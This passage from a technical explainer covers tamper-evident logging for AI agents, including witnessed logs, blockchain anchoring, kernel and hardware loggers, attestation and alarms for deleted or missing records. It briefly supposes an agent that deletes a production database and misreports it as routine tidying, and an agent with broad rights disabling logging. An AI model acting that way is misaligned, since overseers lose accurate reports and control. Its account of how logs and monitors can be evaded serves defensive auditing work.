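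Suppose there are n witnesses and readers accept a head only if k witnesses have signed it. To pass off two conflicting heads, the bank needs 2k signatures in total. Since there are only n witnesses, at least 2k − n of them must have signed both heads. An honest witness never signs both, because no valid consistency proof connects them, so the bank needs at least 2k − n dishonest witnesses.

With 7 witnesses and a threshold of 5, two heads need ten signatures, so at least three witnesses must sign twice. Two dishonest witnesses can't manage it. Other thresholds for the same seven witnesses give different results:

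| Signatures required | Witnesses who must sign both heads | Dishonest witnesses withstood | Witnesses who can be offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 7 | 7 | 6 | 0 |

A higher threshold makes lying harder but breakdowns more likely. Dishonest witnesses can also cause breakdowns by refusing to sign. If two of the seven refuse, a threshold of 5 requires all five honest witnesses to be online all the time, which Meiklejohn and colleagues consider unrealistic. Adding two witnesses and raising the threshold to 6 solves this. At least three witnesses would still have to sign two conflicting versions of the log for a lie to succeed, but one honest witness can be offline even while two dishonest ones refuse to sign.

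The calculation assumes that all readers use the same list of witnesses. Another message on the Sigsum mailing list describes what happens if they don't. If the regulator trusts one set of witnesses and the lawyer an entirely different set, the bank can show each set its own log without anybody noticing, even if every witness is honest. Somebody therefore has to publish one list for everyone, and it should not be the bank.

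Meiklejohn and colleagues simulated the process with a 0.1-second delay on every message. In a set-up modelled on today's certificate logs, a new head collected enough acceptances in 0.48 seconds. In their harshest set-up, with a quarter of the witnesses dishonest and honest ones online only 90% of the time, it took about 3 seconds because the keeper had to retry repeatedly. A reader could then collect a head from the witnesses in about 0.2 seconds. Nearly all of this time was network delay. A bank that used witnesses could cut the exposure window for its records from a day to a few seconds.

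Existing witness networks are still new. transparency.dev reports that custodians around the world hold 15 purpose-built devices, but says that a single team, TrustFabric, vouches for the whole network. TrustFabric is a Google team that also maintains the company's certificate logs. For the arithmetic above, it is safer to count independent organisations than devices. IPng's *Certificate Transparency* lists a testing witness and a staging witness, with the production witness still under construction. transparency.dev's *Releases* reports that one program for running certificate logs can now publish countersigned heads.

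None of this requires the log to be public. A draft submitted to the IETF (2026), the body that publishes internet standards, covers logs kept by the organisation that produces them, such as the bank's. Under the draft, outside witnesses receive the signed heads and either countersign or keep them.

### Anchoring an agent's log on a blockchain

*Anchoring* a log means publishing its head somewhere its keeper can't change it. In Agent Flight Recorder, Bindschaedler and colleagues use a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly so that no single operator can rewrite old entries. They chose this because two companies in a dispute may never have agreed on a witness.

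For each batch of records, the recorder posts to the ledger only the 32-byte hash that links the batch to the one before, and a pointer to the previous hash. The ledger adds the time and the sender's identity. If the bank later posts a different hash for the same batch, the first hash counts and the second is evidence against the bank.

To check record 4, the applicant's lawyer needs the record, its inclusion proof and read access to the blockchain. The bank can encrypt each record with a separate key and give the lawyer only the key for record 4. This works as long as the bank cooperates. If a court orders the bank to hand over the key for a whole batch, the lawyer can read every customer's records in that batch.

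Bindschaedler and colleagues posted 100 anchors on a test network and measured the computation that each required. From this they projected the cost of anchoring 100,000 records, at assumed prices, on Ethereum itself and on a "layer-2" network, which handles transactions separately and settles them on Ethereum in bulk:

| Records per batch | Exposure window | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on layer-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
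| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

The windows assume one record per second. A small lender might need all day to fill a batch of 100, so it should also close batches after a set time. Preparing and signing an anchor raised the slowest 1% of recording times to about 30 milliseconds. That excludes sending the anchor, which the recorder can do in the background.

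The team also tested split views. They recorded one version of a log, anchored it, then made a second version that branched off at one of ten points. Their checks caught all ten split views with anchoring and none without it. This result is weaker than it sounds, because two different logs always have different hashes and the test assumed that the checker knew which anchors to use. In practice the bank has to announce its blockchain identity somewhere. If it gave the regulator one identity and the lawyer another, it could anchor both versions and each would pass. The regulator and the lawyer would therefore still need to check that the bank had announced the same identity to both, though a single announcement is easier to check than thousands of log heads.

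The team did not run a timestamping service or a witnessed log for comparison. They say that hash chains with write-once storage are enough for internal audit, and that parties who have already agreed on an auditor may do better with a transparency log or a timestamping service.

### Who should hold the log head?

A timestamping service is a company that signs a hash together with the current time. The bank could also send its heads to its regulator, or give each customer a receipt. The options compare roughly as follows:

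| Holder | Cost | Delay | Confidentiality | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blockchain | A few dollars per 100,000 records on layer-2 | Seconds to minutes, longer in an outage | Hash is public, records stay private | No party to the dispute controls it |
| Timestamping service | Low | Seconds | Service sees only the hash | Bank chooses and pays it |
| Regulator | Low for the bank, staff time for the regulator | Depends on the reporting schedule | Needs only the hash, may be able to demand the records | Strong, if it has no stake in the case |
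| Customer | Almost nothing | Arrives with the decision | Customer sees her own record and some hashes | Very strong, since she is the likely opponent |

The table omits a weakness of the timestamping service, which signs whatever hash it receives. The bank can therefore have both versions of its log stamped on the same morning. It still couldn't backdate a third version after the complaint arrives.

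Customers have the best motive to keep their receipts, but many will lose them. Each customer also holds only one head, so the bank could give every customer a different one without being detected unless they compare it with something public. If another customer's record is short and predictable, the recipient of an inclusion proof can guess its contents and test each guess against the hash in the proof, unless the bank added a random number before hashing.

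For a bank, the regulator seems the natural holder for the heads, preferably as a witness that demands consistency proofs rather than just filing them away. Giving each customer a receipt would add protection for little extra work. A blockchain makes more sense when one firm's agent hands work to another's across a border and no authority oversees both firms. Any of these holders can fail if nobody checks that the heads arrive on time. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that an operator can delay an anchor on purpose, which would let the bank hold back an awkward batch while it decides what the records should contain.

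### Anchoring a false record

The usual objection to keeping the log with an outside holder is that the holder, like a hash chain, preserves a false entry as faithfully as a true one. A judge or customer may also see the word "blockchain" and wrongly assume that the record's contents have been proven.

The objection is correct, but with anchoring the bank would have to falsify record 3 within minutes of the refusal, before it knows whether this applicant will complain or which fact she will dispute. Without an anchor, it could wait for the complaint and then write whatever record suits its defence. To be safe, an anchored bank would have to falsify records routinely, which involves more staff and more chances of contradiction. But a harness built to record the approved model version, whatever is actually running, would falsify them automatically.

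In Certificate Transparency, a website's owner can spot false entries from outside the log because she knows which certificates she asked for. The loan applicant knows her date of birth, so she could spot the error in record 4 if the bank let her see the record. But she cannot know which model refused her, so to check record 3 she would need evidence from the machine that ran the model.

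## How can records survive when the machine that makes them is compromised?

Record 3 names the model that refused the loan, but the bank's own machine wrote it, and anyone who controls that machine can make it write a false record. To guard against this, the bank can move each record out of an intruder's reach before the intruder takes over the machine. It can also record important events on machines other than the one an intruder is likely to attack.

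Intruders do tamper with logs. *CUSTOS* (Paccagnella, Datta and colleagues, 2020) cites reports that 72% of incident-response specialists have come across tampered logs during an investigation. *HARDLOG* (Ahmad, Lee and Peinado, 2022) states that 72% of investigations found tampering, which is a much stronger claim.

### Six places to record the credit query

When the agent queries the credit bureau, the harness builds the query, the operating system sends it, a gateway may forward it, and the bureau answers. The bank could arrange for a record at any of these points, as well as beneath the operating system or on a separate device.

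| Place | What it can record | What it misses | Who could falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own process | Prompts, the model's answers, tool calls | Whatever the harness skips or misreports | Anyone who controls the harness |
| A gateway for tool calls | The exact query and the reply | Work inside the agent's machine, calls by other routes | Anyone who controls the gateway |
| The operating system's kernel | Programs started, files opened, network connections | What the data mean, and the contents of encrypted messages | Anyone with full control of the machine |
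| The layer beneath the operating system | Disk, memory and network activity | Most of the meaning | Whoever controls that layer, such as a cloud company |
| Separate hardware | Whatever the machine sends it | Whatever the machine withholds | For stored records, anyone who controls the device. For new ones, anyone who controls the machine |
| A remote service | Requests that reach it and its replies | Everything the agent does elsewhere | The service's operator |

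The harness provides the most informative view, but a fault in the harness can spoil both the action and its record, as Dai and colleagues found with SWE-agent.

Ordinary programs have to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or use the network, so the kernel can log these actions even if the programs don't. But the kernel's record of the credit query would show only that the harness contacted the bureau at 10:03. It wouldn't include the wrong date of birth, because the harness normally encrypts the query before the kernel receives it.

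Operating systems often run on top of a hypervisor, a program that lets several virtual machines share one computer. An intruder who controls the operating system would still have to break out of the virtual machine to reach the hypervisor. Ahmad and colleagues considered putting their logger in the hypervisor but decided against it. Sharing a disk through the hypervisor slows every disk access, one fast design slows the system by up to 20% if the system calls on it often, and Windows already uses the hypervisor layer for other purposes.

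Separate hardware and remote log servers store records but don't observe events, so they depend on the machine to send accurate records. The credit bureau, by contrast, takes part in the event, so its record of the query doesn't rely on the bank, although the bank can't choose what the bureau records or how long it keeps the record.

### Why the gateway gives better evidence of effects

Suppose the bank gives the bureau's password only to the gateway and blocks every other network route out of the agent's machine. The agent can then query the bureau only through the gateway. The gateway copies both the outgoing query, including the wrong date of birth, and the file that comes back.

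The harness's record describes what the harness did, but a faulty harness can send one thing and record another. The gateway makes its record from the same data it forwards. Every query must pass through the gateway to reach the bureau, which removes one common cause of omission. The harness can therefore keep a query out of the gateway's log only by not sending it.

Bindschaedler and colleagues use part of this idea in their recorder for AI agents. It intercepts tool calls and stores their results, such as a returned value, an error or a change in a database, but not the agent's interpretation of them. If an agent deletes a production database and then reports that it tidied up some old files, the deletion is still in the record. But once an intruder takes over the agent's host, the recorder's new entries are no longer reliable. A gateway on another machine could keep making true records.

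The gateway still can't record what the agent does with files on its own machine, or why the agent made a call. It can record that the mail server accepted the refusal letter, but not that the applicant received it. An intruder on the agent's machine can send queries, which the gateway will record accurately but attribute to the agent. The gateway also holds the passwords for every tool, which makes it a tempting target, so the people who run the agent should not also administer the gateway.

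### The exposure window

Wherever the bank makes its records, each one has an exposure window, the time between the event and the moment the record is out of an intruder's reach. Multiplying the window by the rate at which the system makes records gives the number at risk:

exposed records = records per second × delay in seconds

A system that makes 200 records a second and secures each one 50 milliseconds after making it has 200 × 0.05 = 10 records exposed at any moment. An intruder who takes full control of the system can change the 10 records exposed at that moment, but older records are safe.

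The ten records are a tiny fraction of the more than 17 million the system makes each day, but they are the most recent, so they probably describe how the attacker got in.

The window also varies, because Linux queues new records and processes them when it has time. According to *Faster Yet Safer*, the delay grows with the load. If the rate rises to 5,000 records a second and the delay to 400 milliseconds, 2,000 records are exposed. On busy servers that log every system call (a program's request to the kernel), the number can reach hundreds of thousands.

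A record can be protected against undetected tampering before it is protected against loss. Once the machine has tagged a record and erased the key, an intruder can still delete the record but can't hide the deletion. Once a copy is on another device, he can't destroy that copy either. A record may be tagged within a microsecond and then sit on the same disk for an hour. If the intruder deletes it during that hour, the auditor will learn that something is missing but not what it was. A bank therefore has two exposure windows to measure, one for undetected changes and one for loss.

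### Waiting for each record, or sending them in batches

The surest way to close both windows is to delay every action until its record is stored safely elsewhere. If the machine is compromised just after the agent sends the credit query, the record of that query has already left the machine.

Sending records to an external storage device adds a delay, which Ahmad and colleagues measured over a USB 3.0 cable. A single block of 512 bytes, about the size of a large log record, took 90 microseconds. At that rate, 2,000 blocks sent one by one would take 181 milliseconds. Sending them together took 4.4 milliseconds, because each transfer has a fixed overhead that a batch incurs only once.

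A busy kernel can make 200,000 records a second. Sending them one at a time would take 18 seconds for every second of work, so kernel logs have to be sent in batches. The agent system, with 200 records a second, would spend only 18 milliseconds of each second waiting, which is less than 2% of its time. Most tool calls also take far longer than the 90-microsecond wait for each record. So although the research on kernel logs treats waiting as too slow, an operator who logs only tool calls can usually wait for each record to be sent.

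Waiting has two complications. A record that leaves before the action can contain only the request, so the result needs a second record, which an intruder may block. An investigator who finds a request without a result at least knows what the agent was about to do. The operator must also decide whether the agent should keep working when the storage device fails, which leaves its actions unrecorded, or stop, which halts loan decisions until someone repairs the device.

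### The attack that these loggers assume

Researchers have built several loggers to shorten the exposure window on ordinary computers, and all of them assume roughly the same attack. The intruder starts with limited access, exploits a flaw to gain full control, and then tries to tamper with the logs. The machine records the intruder's steps reliably until he gains full control. Records made after that cannot be trusted, and the loggers do not try to protect them.

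A dishonest system administrator has full control of the machine from the first day, so there is no period before the compromise for these loggers to protect. The same is true of an AI agent with full administrative rights, so an operator who wants any benefit from the loggers should give the agent an ordinary account.

### HardLog: wait for the dangerous events

Ahmad and colleagues combine waiting and batching. Their logger, HardLog, sends records to a small separate computer attached by USB, which adds each record to the end of its store and accepts no changes. Only an administrator with the right cryptographic key can delete records. The prototype's parts cost $120.

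HardLog treats 11 kinds of system call as critical, mostly those that start a program or change permissions, because attackers usually gain control through one of them. Before a critical call can proceed, HardLog sends the call's record to the device, along with every record still waiting to be sent. The other 33 kinds, such as reading a file or sending a message, proceed at once, and HardLog sends their records afterwards in batches.

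For those batches, Ahmad and colleagues give a formula for the longest possible delay:

d = 2t + c

Here t is the time it takes to send a full buffer, and c is a small constant for the time it takes to interrupt other work. The formula has a 2 because a record that arrives just after one batch starts sending must wait for that batch to finish and then for its own to be sent. A one-megabyte buffer takes about 6 milliseconds to send, so the formula gives 12 milliseconds plus c. In the test, twelve threads each made 10,000 system calls as fast as they could, and the team repeated this 1,000 times. The delay stayed below 15 milliseconds with the one-megabyte buffer and reached 83 milliseconds with a ten-megabyte buffer.

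At 200 records a second, a delay of 15 milliseconds exposes three records. The attacks the team examined took hundreds of milliseconds or more to gain control, so nearly all the evidence would reach the device in time.

HardLog slowed real programs such as Firefox and SQLite by an average of 6.3%. The overhead was much higher for very short system calls, at up to 6.9 times their normal running time. In the same tests, the overhead of Linux's standard audit system, which does not protect its records from tampering, reached 14.8 times the normal running time.

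Because the device holds the records themselves, a crash doesn't set off a false tampering alarm, as it can with loggers that check tags. But the administrator reads the device through the machine it is attached to. An intruder on that machine can't forge the device's replies, but he can block them until someone recovers the machine. If the device fills up, HardLog pauses any program that would create a new record, so neglecting the device can stop work. The threat model also excludes physical attacks, although anyone with physical access to the computer can unplug the device.

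HardLog remains a research prototype. Ahmad and colleagues published the code, which Microsoft archived in August 2025. Gandhi, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), a team that includes all three HardLog researchers, go further in *Rethinking System Audit Architectures for High Event Coverage and Synchronous Log Availability* and aim to secure every record as its event occurs. Guardiola Múzquiz and colleagues offer a simpler write-once device called Socarrat, which costs about €100 and appears to the computer as an ordinary USB disk. A bank that rents its machines from a cloud company can't plug in any such device and would have to send its records to a server elsewhere.

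### QuickLog and Nitro: sign before the queue

A logger can still make tampering detectable without extra hardware. It must tag each record inside the kernel before the record joins the queue, then immediately replace the key used for tagging. Replacing the key gives the records forward integrity.

Speed is the difficulty, because every record needs a new key and standard encryption methods take time to set up each one. QuickLog, the logger that *Faster Yet Safer* introduces, avoids the set-up by using the AES cipher with one fixed key that everybody knows. The secret key goes in separately, mixed into the data before and after the cipher runs:

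output = AES(data ⊕ secret) ⊕ secret

The symbol ⊕ means combining two strings of bits so that each result bit is 1 where the two differ and 0 where they match. The secret can change with every record while the cipher's own key stays the same. An improved version, QuickLog2, tags a 256-byte record in 205 billionths of a second. The system with 200 records a second would therefore spend 41 millionths of each second on tagging.

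QuickLog2 also keeps only 48 bytes of secret data in memory. KennyLoggings, an earlier kernel logger, prepares 200,000 keys in advance, which take up 3.2 megabytes and give an intruder more to steal.

Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, found a middle way between KennyLoggings' separate tags and QuickLog2's single merged one. Their logger, Nitro, keeps one running tag in memory but saves an encrypted copy of it from time to time. In slightly simplified form, it handles each record like this:

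1. It computes a tag for the record with the current key and combines it with the running tag using ⊕.
2. From its current secret state, it derives a new state, a new key and a random-looking mask.
3. If a checkpoint is due, it combines the running tag with the mask and stores the result.
4. It overwrites the old state and key.

An intruder can find the stored checkpoints, but he can't remove their masks without the old states, so he can't recover an earlier tag and present a shortened log as complete. The auditor has the starting state, so she can recompute every checkpoint. Suppose Nitro saves one every 1,000 records and somebody has altered record 3,400. The checkpoints at 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 match and the one at 4,000 doesn't, so she can rely on the first 3,000 records.

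A matching checkpoint helps only if the records before it still exist. Zhao and colleagues concede that an intruder can alter everything that hasn't yet left the machine, and they suggest pairing their method with write-once hardware like HardLog's. *Faster Yet Safer* recommends the same pairing for QuickLog2. With both in place, the tag protects each record immediately and the device copies it milliseconds later.

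Loggers can also lose records simply because a machine is busy. When Zhao and colleagues tested Nitro against other loggers under heavy load, the others dropped between 31% and 98% of their records, while Nitro lost almost none. If a logger drops a record before tagging it, the auditor has nothing to check. An attacker who can keep a machine busy may therefore be able to suppress records without touching the log.

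The reported speeds depend heavily on the test. In Nitro's experiments, QuickLog2 added between 16% and 895% to the test program's processor time. Nitro was 10 to 25 times faster than existing loggers in stress tests and 2 to 10 times faster in more realistic ones. It is faster partly because each processor core has its own key and tag, so no core has to wait for another, and partly because its records are shorter, averaging 24 bytes in one test compared with 850 for the standard Linux tool.

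Simply adding the team's signing method to an existing fast logger raised its overhead almost sixfold and made it lose about 35 times as much data. An operator who adds signatures to a working logger should therefore measure its data loss again.

Nitro is also easier to install. QuickLog2 and KennyLoggings require a modified kernel, which somebody must maintain and rebuild for every update. Nitro uses eBPF, a Linux feature that loads small programs into a running kernel after checking that they are safe. A variant called Nitro-R filters out redundant records before storing them, which reduces the overhead by a further 34% on average. Auditors will never see the discarded records, so the user has to accept the filter's rule for what is redundant.

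### CUSTOS: an enclave that other machines check

QuickLog and Nitro erase old keys because the intruder will eventually be able to read the kernel's memory. Another solution is a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor that the rest of the machine, including the operating system, can't read or change. Intel calls its version SGX and each protected area an enclave. A signing key can stay inside the enclave even after an intruder has taken over the rest of the machine.

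Paccagnella and colleagues' logger, CUSTOS, passes each record into an enclave, which adds it to a running hash. The enclave signs the hash only when another machine requests it, and then starts a new block of records. Because signing is slower than hashing, this lets CUSTOS handle just over a million records a second, compared with 1,266 for an earlier SGX logger on the same hardware.

Each computer on the network regularly picks a few others at random, asks for their latest records, checks the signatures and keeps a copy. A computer that doesn't answer in time, or whose records fail the check, triggers an alarm.

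An intruder who controls many machines might hope that all the copies end up on them. Suppose that he holds one machine and that 50 of the 100 others are also his. If CUSTOS makes four copies, the chance that they all go to his machines is:

50/100 × 49/99 × 48/98 × 47/97 ≈ 5.9%

With ten copies, the chance falls to about 0.06%, but the network has to carry and store far more data.

A test of CUSTOS replayed a recorded attack on one of 100 machines, each of which checked four others every ten seconds. The simulated intruder gained full control and immediately erased the logs, destroying the last two seconds of records, including those that showed how the intruder had gained control. Copies of all earlier records had already left the machine, and the next check raised the alarm three seconds after the erasure. The rented machines only simulated SGX hardware, so the test provides evidence about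 the checking scheme but little about the enclave. On a real SGX machine, CUSTOS slowed applications by between 1.3% and 6.4% compared with ordinary logging. The checks added at most 2.7% to network traffic.

CUSTOS can't tell a crash from an attack, because either can leave a machine without a valid signed block. Paccagnella and colleagues suggest comparing the alarm with outside evidence, such as data from the power supply. An intruder may also leave the logs alone until he has achieved his goal. By then other machines have copies of the logs showing his earlier steps, but someone has to read them to notice him.

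The bank's management controls all the machines that would check one another. But outsiders can also check CUSTOS's signatures, so the bank could give its regulator one of the machines that hold copies.

### What remote attestation proves

A signature from an enclave is useful only to someone who knows which program is running inside. Remote attestation provides that information as a signed hardware statement of which software a machine is running. If the applicant's lawyer hires an expert to check the bank's logger, the process is roughly as follows:

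1. When the logger loads, the hardware computes a hash of its code and keeps it where running software can't change it.
2. The expert sends the machine a random number.
3. The hardware signs the hash, the random number and the logger's public key, using a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified.
4. The expert checks the signature and compares the hash with that of a logger whose code she has examined.

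The random number prevents the bank from replaying an old statement. If everything matches, she knows that a genuine chip loaded that exact program and that the public key belongs to it. She can then check the logger's ordinary signatures without repeating the attestation for every record. This saves time because attestation can be slow. Paccagnella and colleagues measured 734 milliseconds for one signed statement on a TPM, a small security chip found in many computers.

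She knows from the match which program is running, but that program could still contain a mistake. A routine update also changes the hash, so it looks the same as tampering. *A practical approach for updating an integrity-enforced operating system* (Ozga, Le Quoc and Fetzer, 2021) describes how such updates produce so many false alarms that the monitoring becomes unreliable. The bank can prevent these alarms by adding each new version's hash to a list of approved software. Whoever controls that list decides which software counts as legitimate, so the lawyer would want someone other than the bank to review it.

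Restarts give an intruder another opportunity to tamper with records. An enclave can save its state to the ordinary disk in encrypted form, and an intruder who can't read that state may still be able to replace it with an older copy. CUSTOS guards against this with a hardware counter that can only go up. Such counters can wear out after about a million uses, so CUSTOS advances its counter only once each time it starts.

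Hardware flaws undermine attestation more directly. An attacker who extracts the key that signs the statements can vouch for a logger that never ran, and the expert's check will succeed. Keys can leak through side channels, which are unintended clues such as a program's timing or its pattern of memory use. Paccagnella and colleagues assume that the enclave's cryptographic code has no such leaks and treat the problem as a separate field of study. A reader of the bank's log would rely on the same assumption.

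### Attesting the model that refused the loan

Attestation could supply the evidence the applicant lacks for record 3. An enclave would load the model and hash its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), instructions and settings. For each answer, the enclave would sign those hashes with the input and output. If an engineer had changed the instructions that morning, their hash would differ from the approved one, and he couldn't make the enclave sign the old hash.

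Bindschaedler and colleagues record hashes of the agent's program and its tools, but software on the host supplies them. An intruder on the host can therefore submit the approved hash while running a different program. Attestation moves the hashing into hardware that the intruder doesn't control.

A large language model is hard to run inside an enclave because it needs many gigabytes of memory, and the SGX machines in the CUSTOS study had 128 megabytes of protected memory for all their enclaves. Newer processors can protect an entire virtual machine, and some AI chips extend similar protection to their own memory. Putting only the logger in an enclave and leaving the model outside takes less protected memory. But the logger then has to rely on the server for the model's name, and it will put a valid signature on a record even if that name is false.

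The same weakness affects everything that comes from outside the enclave. An attested harness would log the wrong date of birth in record 4 exactly as it sent it, and the attestation would not reveal the error. If the bank buys its model as an online service, an attestation of the bank's own machine also can't show which model answered, so the vendor would have to provide its own attestation. *LibSEAL* (Aublin, Kelbert and colleagues, 2018) applied trusted execution to a similar problem, helping users of services such as shared documents find out whether the service has damaged their data.

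The bank's management is harder to guard against than an intruder, because it owns the computer. If the bank keeps the machine in its own building, it has unlimited time to attempt a physical attack. If the model ran on a cloud company's hardware instead, the people with a motive to tamper would not have physical access, but the applicant would have to trust the cloud company not to help the bank.

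## How can operators notice tampering or missing records as they occur?

Hash chains, witnesses and write-once devices preserve evidence of tampering, but somebody still has to look at it. If the bank checks its loan log only when a customer sues, it may learn of a change months late, after the backups that could have restored the record have expired. Automatic monitoring can cut the delay to hours or minutes. It relies on a few warning signs that all have innocent causes too, so an alarm is a reason to investigate rather than proof of tampering.

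Alarms for tampering or missing records should come from a separate system, run by people who don't run the log. Otherwise anyone who can interfere with the log can also turn off the alarms.

### Changed settings and unusual deletions

An easy way to hide an action is to switch off logging first. Anyone with sufficient rights can do this, including an AI agent whose permissions are too broad. Cloud platforms normally record the command that switches logging off, so a monitoring program can watch for it. MITRE ATT&CK's *Detection Strategy for Disable or Modify Cloud Logs* (2025) covers commands that stop a log, delete it or change where its records go. Elastic's *AWS CloudTrail Log Deleted*, a ready-made rule for the delete command, runs every five minutes and searches the previous six, so consecutive searches overlap by a minute.

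Many of these alarms will have harmless causes. Vectra AI's *AWS Logging Disabled* lists two possible causes: an attacker covering their tracks and an administrator making normal changes. For example, an engineer who replaces an old log with a new one has to turn the old one off.

This alarm can't depend on the log that has just stopped. GuardDuty, Amazon's service for detecting threats in customers' cloud accounts, receives events through what AWS's *GuardDuty foundational data sources* calls an "independent and duplicated stream", so it should keep receiving them if someone stops the bank's own log. An administrator who controls both could still turn both off, so the bank should have different people control them.

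Shortening the *retention period*, the time the system keeps records, is less conspicuous. New records keep arriving, and the system erases old ones automatically, without anyone issuing a delete command. If an engineer cuts the loan log's retention period from five years to seven days, record 3 could disappear before the applicant has found a lawyer.

A shorter retention period can also be meant to save storage or comply with a privacy rule. Software vendors change how retention works too. *Copilot Retention Policies Cover for Interactions and Memory* (Redmond, 2026) reports that Microsoft is separating the policies for its Copilot assistant from those for its Teams chat program. After such a change, a customer may need to check which policy covers which records. The log system has only the current setting, so the monitor needs its own copy of the approved period for comparison.

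*Former Employee Of Technology Company Sentenced To Six Years In Prison* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2023) describes a deliberate change of this kind. In December 2020 Nickolas Sharp, a senior developer, downloaded gigabytes of confidential data from his employer, which the press identified as the network-equipment maker Ubiquiti. Prosecutors said he altered log retention policies to hide what he had done and renamed session files so that colleagues would appear responsible. He then joined the team responding to the breach and, while working on it, sent the company an anonymous ransom note demanding 50 bitcoin, then worth about $1.9 million. He pleaded guilty in February 2023 and was sentenced to six years in prison that May.

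Sharp was also the company's cloud administrator, according to *Former Employee Of Technology Company Pleads Guilty To Stealing Confidential Data* (2023), an earlier statement from the same office. The MITRE strategy lets users list the roles that may change logging, which reduces false alarms, but an alarm that ignored everyone on such a list would probably have ignored Sharp. It is safer to compare each change with a request that a second person has approved. The alarm should also reach someone outside the response team, because Sharp was on that team.

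Neither statement mentions an alarm about the retention policies. According to the earlier one, Sharp had been hiding his internet address behind a commercial privacy service, but an outage at his home happened to expose it while he was copying the data.

Intruders can also delete records directly. Deletion is routine in any log with a retention period, so the monitor has to compare each deletion with the schedule. If records are kept for five years, the deletion of 40,000 on the night they reach that age is expected, but someone should investigate if a single record from last Tuesday disappears. The cause may be a faulty clean-up program, a move to new storage, or a customer's legal request to have her data erased. The monitor needs its own list or count of the records that should exist, because a deleted record leaves nothing in the log to trigger an alert.

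### Gaps, silences and planted events

If the log server receives record 4,117 and then record 4,119, record 4,118 is missing. Someone may have deleted it or blocked it on the way. More often, the harness crashed after assigning the number, the network lost the record, or the record is late, so the monitor has to wait a while before raising the alarm. The log server should check the numbers, because an intruder on the sending machine could renumber records it hasn't sent yet. This check can't detect that the newest records are missing, since no later number has arrived.

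A *heartbeat* lets operators notice when logging has stopped. It is a short message that the logging software sends at fixed intervals, say once a minute, even when there is nothing to log. The bank may receive no applications for an hour overnight, and without heartbeats it couldn't tell that quiet hour from a logging failure. Restarts, updates and network faults also interrupt heartbeats, so the bank might set the alarm to go off after three misses in a row. Another machine has to check for the heartbeats, because the logging machine can't raise the alarm if it has stopped.

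A heartbeat should include the number of records so far and the latest log head. Otherwise, the part of the software that sends heartbeats could keep running after the part that writes records has failed, and operators might not notice.

The harness may fail to record some events even when the numbering is complete and the heartbeats are regular. The operator can find such omissions by submitting test events. For instance, a separate system could submit a loan application from a fictitious customer once an hour and check that all six records arrive. Because this system keeps its own list of what it sent, it can detect a missing record even if the harness never assigned it a number.

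Bertram (2026), in *Troubleshoot Missing AI Prompts in Purview Activity Explorer*, uses this method when the text of users' requests is missing from Microsoft's audit tool. He sends one harmless made-up request through Copilot and then makes four checks:

1. Is auditing turned on?
2. Does the collection policy keep the text?
3. Does the investigator's account have permission to read it?
4. Is this one of the gaps that Microsoft documents as normal?

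The third check is easy to forget. The text may be safely in the system while the person looking for it sees a blank.

Planted events test only the route they take, so a fictitious refusal doesn't test whether the harness records approvals properly. They can also stop working if the log's administrators learn to recognise them, because a dishonest administrator could make sure those records always arrive. Their names and amounts should vary, and the administrators shouldn't know them in advance.

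### A scheduled hash check

Hash checks can detect changes to records that are already in the log. Amazon's CloudTrail has a well-documented system for these checks. CloudTrail logs actions in a customer's Amazon cloud account, such as an administrator changing a setting. If the bank stored its loan log in an Amazon account, CloudTrail could show who had shortened the retention period, but it wouldn't contain the agent's query to the credit bureau.

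AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity* describes the process:

1. CloudTrail delivers log files to the customer's storage and computes a hash of each one.
2. Every hour it also delivers a *digest file*, which lists the past hour's log files and their hashes.
3. It signs the digest with a private key. Each digest also includes the signature of the one before.
4. The customer can then check the digests with the public key, and the log files against the digests.

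The linked signatures join the hourly digests into a chain. CloudTrail keeps the private key, so a bank administrator who edits a log file can't sign a new digest to match. The digests can also serve as a heartbeat, because they let the customer establish that CloudTrail delivered no log files in a given period.

AWS's *Enabling log file integrity validation for CloudTrail* explains that customers who set up a new log through the website get digests by default. But an altered file can go unnoticed until the customer checks the log files against the digests, so the bank needs to schedule that check.

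AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity with the Amazon CLI* describes a ready-made tool for this. The tool starts with the newest digest in the chosen period, checks that it is in its original location, and verifies its signature. It then checks the hash of every log file on the digest's list before moving back an hour to the previous digest. Each failure could have a guilty or an innocent explanation:

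| Result | Possible tampering | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Log file's hash doesn't match | Somebody edited the file | Another program opened the file and saved it differently |
| Log file not found | Somebody deleted it | The retention period ended |
| Digest not found | Somebody deleted it to prevent the check | The retention period ended |
| Digest's signature fails | Somebody edited the digest | The file became damaged |
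| Digest has moved | Somebody substituted a copy | An archiving program moved it |

The tool's summary can show every log file as valid even when a digest is invalid. In AWS's example, one of 23 digests has an invalid signature, and the summary shows 22 of 23 digests and 63 of 63 log files as valid. The tool can't check files that appear only in an invalid digest, so the 63 presumably exclude files from the hour that digest covers. An alarm triggered only by invalid log files would miss the invalid digest.

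The tool also ignores any file that isn't listed in a digest, so the check would still succeed if somebody put a forged log file in the same folder. An investigator who wants to rely on a particular file has to run the tool in its detailed mode and confirm that the file appears in the results.

How far back each check goes also matters. If the bank checks only the previous day's files each night, it will miss a change that someone makes today to a file from March. An hourly check of recent files and a weekly check of all files would cover both new and old records.

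Someone other than the log's administrator should run these checks, because a dishonest administrator could report success without running them. The ready-made tool can't check moved or downloaded files, so an outside auditor working from copies would need a different one. AWS publishes the steps for writing such a tool, from choosing the right public key to comparing the hashes.

### A thousand tool calls, or 996?

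*Reconciliation* means comparing two independently made records of the same events to find differences. Unlike a hash check, it can reveal events that one of the records never captured. If the bank's gateway shows 1,000 tool calls for Monday and the agent's own log shows 996, the difference suggests that the agent's log is missing at least four calls.

It looks as though the log lacks four calls, but the totals alone can't establish that. The bank has to match the calls one by one. Suppose it finds that 994 calls appear in both logs, six appear only in the gateway's, and two appear only in the agent's. That makes eight differences, and most of them have a simple explanation:

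| Where the call appears | Number | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway only | 3 | The connection timed out and the harness tried again, but recorded only one attempt |
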